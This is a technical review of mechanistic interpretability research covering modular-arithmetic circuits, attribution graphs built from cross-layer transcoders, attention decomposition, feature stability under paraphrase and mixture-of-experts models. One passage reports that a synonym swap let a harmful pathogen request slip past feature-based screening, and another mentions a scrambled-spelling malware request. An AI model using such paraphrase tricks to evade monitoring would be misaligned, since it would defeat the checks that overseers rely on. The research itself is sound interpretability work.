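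Their model is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, since 66 = 6 × 11, the answer to 40 + 50 with $n = 66$ can be found from its remainders after division by 6 and by 11. These are 0 and 2, and the only number below 66 with both remainders is 24. The numbers that share a remainder, such as 0, 6, 12, ..., 60, form a coset. A neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to every member of this coset, because $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/66) = \cos(2\pi a/6)$ depends only on the remainder after division by 6.

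A prime number such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle for a given frequency. At $k = 17$, moving one place around the circle means adding 7, so one approximate coset is 56, 4, 11, 18, 25. A wave of that frequency has similar values on all five. The network finds the answer by combining approximate cosets from several frequencies. Suppose we list 11 and the 11 nearest numbers on each side of it on the circles for $k = 3$, 15 and 17. Each list has 23 numbers, but the number 11 is the only one on all three.

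The number of frequencies required grows slowly with $n$. If a network learns $m$ frequencies at random and weights them equally, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

With $\delta = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.9$, eight frequencies are enough for $n = 59$. Making $n$ a hundred times larger raises the number only to 14. Fewer can also work, as the example with three frequencies shows.

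They tested the theory on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$ in MLPs, Clocks and Pizzas. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with such sums usually left accuracy unchanged. Later layers of transformers also needed terms that depend on $a + b$, while separate waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough in MLPs. With $n = 66$, every design favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

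McCracken and colleagues also found why fully connected networks had seemed so different from transformers. Earlier studies had given fully connected networks a separate input for each number, whereas transformers learn an embedding. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer made the fully connected networks switch from about $n/2$ frequencies to a handful, so attention was not responsible for the difference. The researchers don't know why either change has this effect.

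The claim of a single algorithm is weaker than it sounds. They prove that any neuron that responds to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ is active on approximate cosets, so much of the abstract algorithm follows once a network has such neurons. The algorithm is also described loosely enough to include both the Clock and the Pizza. The substantial findings are that all the designs learn single-frequency neurons and that networks with an embedding learn few frequencies.

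### Four designs on the same task

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of network more directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They trained hundreds of networks with $n = 59$ and learned embeddings, across two fully connected designs and two transformer designs. Of the fully connected designs, MLP-Add adds the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ before the first layer, while MLP-Concat places them side by side, so each number has its own weights.

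For each frequency, they took the inputs to all the first-layer neurons with that frequency, before the ReLU, and examined the shape that these form over all pairs $(a, b)$. A neuron of this kind receives

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R).$$

If the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal, this is

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi_L - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi_L .$$

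Every neuron then depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the summed points, and the pairs fill a flat disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons together depend on all four cosines and sines, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

| Design | How it combines $a$ and $b$ | Typical shape in the first layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP-Add | Adds the embeddings | Disc |
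| Constant attention | Adds fixed linear functions of them | Disc |
| Learned attention | Weights depend on the input | Disc |
| MLP-Concat | Separate weights for each | Torus |

In example networks of the first three designs, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, while in MLP-Concat four dimensions explained about a quarter each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took their Clock and Pizza examples from the networks Zhong and colleagues published, so the original Clock also has a disc in its first layer. Counting holes in the shapes gave mostly the same classification across 100 training runs per model. In deeper networks, the later layers of every design tended towards a circle.

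They also recorded which pair $(a, b)$ activates each neuron most and compared the resulting distributions between designs, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The two transformers differed by 0.03. MLP-Add differed from them by 0.10 and 0.12. MLP-Concat differed from the other three designs by 0.17 to 0.29, and the largest difference was from MLP-Add, the other fully connected design.

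Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers use the same algorithm, and that the Clock described in 2023 doesn't arise naturally. Their evidence that the two share a first-layer shape is strong, but some of their other results show that the two compute the answer somewhat differently. Gradient symmetricity, a measure from Zhong and colleagues, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. The two transformers differed by 0.77 on this measure, although they were closer to each other than to either fully connected design. Some neurons in the learned-attention models also received terms that depend on $a + b$ jointly, which suggests that attention does part of the multiplication.

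### Which network was easier to explain?

The algorithm was about equally hard to find in both kinds of network. Researchers tried the Fourier transform because they knew the mathematics of the task, and it exposed the structure in both. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, by Nguyen (2026), shows how much this knowledge matters. Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, a task on which earlier work had found no clear pattern of frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had warned that exact analysis of operations other than addition would be challenging.

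But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$, which is 17 modulo 113. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, without changing the weights, the share of neurons with a single dominant frequency rose from 0 to 97 per cent. A researcher who didn't know about the exponents could have called the same network uninterpretable.

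Verification has gone further for models without learned attention. For the constant-attention model, Yip and colleagues proved limits on how far the neurons' sum can be from the integral, using an amount of computation that grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of input pairs. This is close to the standard that ARC applies to AlgZoo. The proved limits on relative error were 0.48 to 0.70, while the true errors were 0.03 to 0.05, so the proof explains only part of the method's accuracy. It also doesn't apply to every network, since every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights in only 100 of 151 training runs. None of these studies gives a comparable proof for a transformer with learned attention. Nanda and colleagues relied on running the model and ablating parts of it.

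The fully connected network's weights were easier to describe than the transformer's. The network trained by He and colleagues has about 23,600 weights, but four numbers per neuron (a frequency, a phase and two magnitudes) describe nearly all of them. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has roughly 226,000 weights, spread over the embedding, four heads, the MLP layer and the output matrix. The transformer uses fewer frequencies, but a learned embedding would also have reduced the number in a fully connected network.

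These results provide little evidence about which kind of language model would be easier to explain. The transformer reads only two numbers and sometimes an equals sign, so it gains almost nothing from using the same matrices at many positions. Both Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues also left out LayerNorm. Modular addition has an exact formula for the right answer, which is rarely true of text. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which extends the analysis to sums of more than two numbers, says that fully understanding how transformers and language models do modular addition remains challenging.

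Some evidence suggests that the mechanism carries over to harder arithmetic. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task, the inputs to one neuron almost perfectly match Gromov's formula at frequency 11. Extending the explanation to other algebraic tasks has been harder. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a generalisation of the Clock for any group (a set with an operation that behaves like addition or like the composition of permutations). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then trained models on permutations under identical conditions and found that the models used cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain every group, but they did not test groups between the extremes of addition and permutations.

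## Tracing a computation through a whole transformer

Researchers could follow modular addition from the embeddings to the logits because they already knew a formula for the task. Nobody has such a formula for ordinary text, so the main alternative is to take a single prompt, rewrite the transformer as something close to a fully connected network, and trace which of its units led to the next token. Researchers call the result an attribution graph.

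### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A feature in a CLT also reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the imitated output of that MLP layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k} .$$

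JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features off.

Because CLT features can write to many layers, the paths in a CLT's graph are shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merged them into features in the first layer. In one comparison, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But merging can also hide interactions between features. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the original model does this too, the CLT's graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

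Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its largest CLT, the model's top next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The CLT's average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku the error was 21.7 per cent, with 235 active features. Errors of this size do more damage when all the MLP layers are replaced than when only one is, because each layer receives the distorted output of the layers before it.

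### Making the links linear

The replacement model's output differs from the original model's half the time, so it can't be relied on to explain a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run, and add the CLT's error back at every layer as a constant. For example, if one coordinate of an MLP layer's output is 5 and the CLT gives 4.4, the error term is 0.6.

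The local model then reproduces every activation and output exactly on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the CLT is accurate, because the error terms would make up the whole difference even if the CLT always returned zero.

The only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the local model can be viewed as one very large fully connected network that spans all the token positions. The input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum,

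$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

over all earlier features $s$, the token embeddings and the error terms. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through residual connections and frozen attention heads. Suppose that a feature at the word "Dallas" has activation 2, that a head at the last word gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.4, and that the head's OV circuit connects the feature to a later one with strength 1.5. The contribution is 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. In the real model, a stronger "Dallas" feature might also change the 0.4, but the local model keeps it fixed.

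So the method explains a transformer by turning it into a fully connected network, although the weights between positions hold for one prompt only.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with "Austin". The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is to remove most of them.

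For this, the researchers need to know how much each node matters to the output, including through intermediate steps. They take the absolute size of every link and divide the links into each node by their total. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

For example, suppose the "Austin" logit receives 3 from a "Texas" feature and 1 from an error term, and the "Texas" feature receives 3 from the token "Dallas" and 1 from another error term. "Texas" then has an influence of 0.75 on the logit, and "Dallas" has an influence of 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. The two error terms together account for the remaining 0.44. If every step had the same share of error, a four-step path would trace only 0.32 of the influence back to the tokens, which is one reason the CLT's shorter paths help. In one of Ameisen and colleagues'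 examples, the share traced back to the tokens was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links, but the graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

People then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, the words they promote and the features they connect to. They also group features by hand when the differences between them don't matter for the prompt. In the Dallas graph, the groups include "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". A shortcut also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

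Finally, Lindsey and colleagues tested these groups in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. They ran the method on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues found similar groups among the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so the "Texas" step doesn't seem to be an artifact of the CLT.

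Some parts of these tests are weaker evidence than they look. The method fixes activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects before that layer automatically match the graph's direct links. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns fixed during their interventions, and typically report the layer range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answer, which these choices can't guarantee.

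### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

On some prompts, there are too many error terms to trace the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal.

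On other prompts, the model's answer depends on a feature being off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model made up an answer has to include the suppressed features, but the graph shows only active ones. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but choosing such a comparison requires knowing what to look for.

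Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs made this worse, even though they reconstructed the model's activations better.

A stricter test is to change something in the replacement and check whether the same change has the same effect in the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as a basic requirement for a replacement model. One layer after a change, the effects in Ameisen and colleagues' local model and in the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects matched less well with larger dictionaries. Rankings were more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's calculated influence on another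 and the measured effect of removing it. I would trust a graph for choosing which features to test, but not for predicting how much the output will change.

### Too many paths through attention

Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns also leave out why a head attended where it did. QK attribution can explain a single head's scores, but first we need to know which heads carried a given link, which is surprisingly hard to determine.

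Between two features in different layers, a signal can skip each attention layer through the residual connection or pass through any one of its heads. With 32 heads per layer, that makes 33 options at each step:

$$\text{number of paths} = (1 + H)^L .$$

One attention layer gives 33 paths, two give 1,089 and five give about 39 million. These figures count only the choice of heads, and a signal can also stop at different positions on the way, which adds many more paths. The total strength of a link is easy to calculate, because one backward pass multiplies the layers together without listing the paths, but dividing that total among individual paths becomes unmanageable.

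A CLT doesn't solve this. It replaces the MLP layers between two features, but the attention layers are still there.

Kamath and colleagues instead put features at every layer, so each link in the graph crosses only one attention layer. A head $h$ then contributes

$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

to the link between features $s$ and $t$. Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the feature directions, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight. With 32 heads there are only 32 such terms.

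They tried three methods. One replaced each attention layer with sparse units, and another added sparse autoencoders on the attention layers' outputs. In both cases, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs. So they chose the third method, which used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream itself. With this method, links through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the connection from one feature to the next may hold only for the prompt being studied. Transcoders were meant to solve this problem.

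The change revealed mechanisms that the older graphs had missed. For example, when given a French sentence that calls for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku completes it with "grand" (big). The original graph linked "small" features to "large" features but didn't show what turned one into the other. The new graph traced the links to a limited set of heads whose attention depended partly on "opposite" features. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features on the query side, the model produced synonyms of "petit" instead.

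### Sparse replacements for attention

If attention layers had something like a transcoder, researchers could trace both kinds of layer in the same way. Anthropic's researchers tried to build one, but reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that the results were "always somewhat messy". They suspected poor optimisation more than a flaw in the idea.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, proposed a replacement called Lorsa. It swaps a layer's few heads for thousands of much simpler ones. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction $w_v$ at the attended positions and writes a single direction $w_o$:

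$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{out}_i = z_i\, w_o .$$

At each position, only the heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute to the output. Each head's activity is a single number, so researchers can list the texts that activate the head most, as they do for a neuron. They can also see how much each earlier word contributed to that number.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
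| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

He and colleagues couldn't simplify the QK circuits in the same way. Performance dropped markedly when they gave these circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads have, so they kept the full size and had groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit to save parameters. A Lorsa head copies something simple, but the rule for where it attends can be as complicated as an original head's.

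On Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to describe as features from sparse autoencoders. In 24 automated comparisons by layer, Lorsa did better in six and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several original heads. One of them predicts "you" by induction, and its behaviour is split almost equally between two original heads in the same layer. As with earlier sparse imitations of attention layers, these results don't show that the original model has units like the Lorsa heads.

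An arithmetic example shows how several narrow units can combine. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

According to the project page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the team behind Lorsa introduced complete replacement models in February 2026. These combine Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and the MLP layers with sparse units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as nodes, and selecting one shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Neuronpedia gives no error figures there. Such figures matter here because both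 kinds of replacement layer introduce errors, which is why Kamath and colleagues gave up on replacing attention layers.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but part of each link between CLT features is the same for every input, like the weight between two neurons in a plain fully connected network. This part is the direct route from feature $i$ to feature $j$ through the residual stream. It has a fixed strength $V_{ij}$, as it does between ordinary transcoder features.

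Unfortunately, many large values of $V_{ij}$ are interference weights between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each link by how often and how strongly the two features coincide:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij} .$$

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this weighting brought many sensible connections to the top of the list. But it also removes real inhibition, because if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together and their weighted link is zero.

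Fixed links were easiest to read when Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on two-digit addition. One feature is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The model needs such intermediate features because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. A feature that is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers. The researchers could check these features on all 10,000 sums, and found that they had mislabelled several when working from ordinary text, including the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which they had taken to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts are probably even less reliable, because nobody can check them exhaustively.

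It is also possible to trace many prompts separately and compare the results. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this with a method called ACC++, which works on the original model and needs no replacement. For each head that matters, it goes through four steps:

1. Split the residual stream at the attending position into the outputs of earlier components.
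2. Split each output again along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.

Suppose a head's score for one position is 2, the sum of contributions of 1.5, 1 and −0.5 from three signals, and its only competitor scores 0. The attention weight is 0.88. Removing the largest signal lowers it to 0.62, and also removing the next largest lowers it to 0.38. Both signals belong to the circuit because removing them takes the weight below a threshold of 0.5. ACC++ does the same at the attended position, then repeats the process for the components that sent the signals.

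Franco and colleagues applied it to a task that researchers have studied for years, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with the right name, "Mary". They found more than one circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separated clusters, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more clusters, which followed the wording of the sentence.

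The clusters in GPT-2 share many components, including a head that copies the right name to the output, but this head finds the name in different ways. If the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automated labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair". This can't work if the right name comes first, so the model then relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit averaged over both kinds of sentence would include this head but wouldn't show that it receives different information in each.

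This is good evidence that one circuit per task is too coarse, at least for these models. The labels are less certain, because a language model wrote and judged them, and 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test for having a consistent meaning. ACC++ also doesn't trace what led an MLP layer to send a signal. On the Dallas prompt, it found that an MLP layer in Gemma-2 2B made a later head look for geographic associations at "Dallas", and that this head moved "Austin" to the last word. If an MLP layer had computed that Dallas is in Texas, the trace would not include that step.

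### What paraphrases do to the features

A useful explanation should survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in five model families. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before the target, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. This score is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The averages over all layers were:

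| Model | Replacement | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
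| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.13 means about five. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, a synonym swap changed the top features for a sentence about growing a pathogen to features about workplace culture. Someone who screened requests by reading the features would have blocked the original and let the paraphrase through.

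Ladner and Althoff caution that the model itself may respond differently to the new wording. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word on 21 per cent of the paraphrases that swapped in a single synonym, and a faithful description of GPT-2 would have to change in those cases too. Some changes are also harmless, since a feature that detects a particular word ought to switch off when that word disappears.

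But the model's fragility is unlikely to explain all of the instability. GPT-2's transcoder features were much more stable than its SAE features, while in Gemma 2 the SAE features were more stable. The two tools describe different activations, so their results needn't match exactly, but such large differences suggest that the stability of an explanation depends heavily on the tool.

Ladner and Althoff also measured faithfulness more directly. For a set of inputs around each sentence, they calculated a proven upper limit on the difference between a layer's true output and its replacement's. In GPT-2, this limit grew in later layers, and so did the largest differences they observed. Retraining one SAE with the limit as part of its objective reduced the limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay on the list for every input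 in the set. The proofs treat each layer separately because the method can't yet handle a whole language model.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Transcoders and Lorsa each use a new network to imitate one kind of layer. Parameter decomposition splits the original network's weights instead, so the same procedure can work on both attention and MLP layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) demonstrated an earlier version on toy models. The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, which found a query piece that several heads share, works on a complete small language model.

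The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .$$

A piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. If $V_c = (1, 0)$ and the input is $(0, 2)$, the piece contributes nothing, so one could delete it without changing the result. Training looks for pieces that are unnecessary on as many inputs as possible, with a small auxiliary network estimating how necessary each piece is at each token. Call this estimate $g_c$, between 0 and 1. The decomposed model multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$:

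$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1 .$$

A piece with $g_c = 1$ must be kept, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be kept, removed or partly removed. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice.

The method needs to test removing different combinations of pieces because some pieces cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would count both as unnecessary. Removing just one changes the logit by 3, so the method has to count both as necessary. It can't try every combination, so it tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage.

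Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model, but not the embedding and output matrices. This left about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all the pieces present, 2.84 with random partial removals, and between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, with only the pieces marked as necessary. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 per cent of its training, so the omitted pieces contain a fair amount of what it learned.

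The results were worse under deliberate attack. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful removals and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that removing the wrong combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces can ruin the output.

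They also compared parameter decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers. Parameter decomposition increased the loss less for the same number of active units, whichever way the units were counted. But the comparison favoured it, because it is trained on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. When both methods had the same training goal, parameter decomposition was no longer clearly ahead, although it did better when the test differed from the training goal.

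Because the pieces belong to the model's own weights, researchers can edit them directly, as Bushnaq and colleagues did to change part of how the model predicts emotions. Some pieces, however, seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or negative, much as gated neurons do. The original activation functions and softmax stay in place between the pieces, so the links between pieces aren't linear, unlike those between CLT features.

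Bushnaq and colleagues say that the approach can readily be applied to any architecture. In principle, researchers could then decompose a fully connected network and a transformer in the same way and compare how many pieces each needs. Scale is the obvious obstacle, since a model with 67 million parameters is less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) compares a related method with transcoders on models as large as Qwen2.5-3B (about three billion parameters), but one of its tests on GPT-2 small covers only a single weight matrix.

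## Expert routing, recurrent state and other departures from the standard transformer

Researchers built most current interpretability methods for transformers that apply the same attention and MLP layers to every token. Many newer language models change that design by sending each token to a few of many small MLPs, replacing attention with a fixed-size running memory, or making attention heads share keys and values. Each change leaves part of the standard design in place, and the methods that rely on that part usually still work.

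### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the router scores all of a layer's small MLPs, or experts, for each token, and the layer runs only the $k$ with the highest scores:

$$s = W_r x, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. The weights $g_i$ are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer returns $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_2(x)$ and never runs the other two. Some models calculate the weights over the chosen experts only, and some add a shared expert that runs on every token.

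For a fixed choice of experts and fixed weights, the layer is a sum of small MLPs, and researchers can study its neurons as usual. But when the choice changes, the layer's output can jump. For example, say the second and third experts both have scores very close to 1 and would output 5 and −5. Whichever is chosen gets a weight of about 0.21, so a tiny change in $x$ that swaps one for the other changes the layer's output by about 2.1. A ReLU network's output can't jump like this, although its slope can change suddenly. Attribution patching relies on slopes, so it can't detect that a swap is near.

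Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with interventions. Patching an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers select, so a researcher can't easily separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the new experts. Researchers could separate the two by holding the routing fixed, just as attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, but the explanation would then leave out why the router selected those experts.

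Researchers also have more to search in an MoE model. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts in each of its 30 layers and runs eight of them per token, so there are about 1.4 trillion possible combinations in a single layer. Each layer has 92,224 neurons, including those in its shared expert, compared with 10,240 in the dense (non-MoE) Gemma 3 4B. An explanation of the whole model has to cover all of these neurons, but only 7,744 per layer run on any one token, so an explanation of a single prompt needn't be larger than usual.

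### Neurons inside experts

Routing could make individual neurons easier to describe. If Korean text and HTTP requests go to different experts, no neuron has to respond to both. Features in experts that never run together also can't interfere with each other inside the layer, which reduces the disadvantage of giving each feature its own neuron. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites experiments on toy models in which superposition decreased as the router chose a smaller share of the experts.

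They looked for the same effect in 12 language models, using 58 properties of tokens, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX or program code. For each property, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with and without it, then trained linear classifiers on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 neurons. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the model has a neuron that tracks the property. In MoE models, one neuron often did nearly as well as several, while dense models with a similar number of active parameters did much worse with only one.

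The gap was smallest for Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and larger for models that run a smaller share. Total size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since OLMoE-1B-7B, which has seven billion parameters and uses about one billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B.

But the test favours MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues trained each classifier only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They balanced the tokens with and without each property before this filtering, which can unbalance them again. If 90 per cent of the remaining tokens have the property, a classifier that always predicts the property gets an F1 score of 0.95. They also reported the score of the best expert in the best layer. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives 1,024 chances to find a good neuron,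 compared with one per layer in a dense model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with 1,500 two-word phrases was stricter. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B's routed experts, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the right phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases. The figure was 0.0 per cent for the dense Gemma 3 4B and 0.6 per cent for the dense Qwen 3 4B. It was 0.9 per cent for a second set of Gemma 4 neurons, presumably those of the shared expert.

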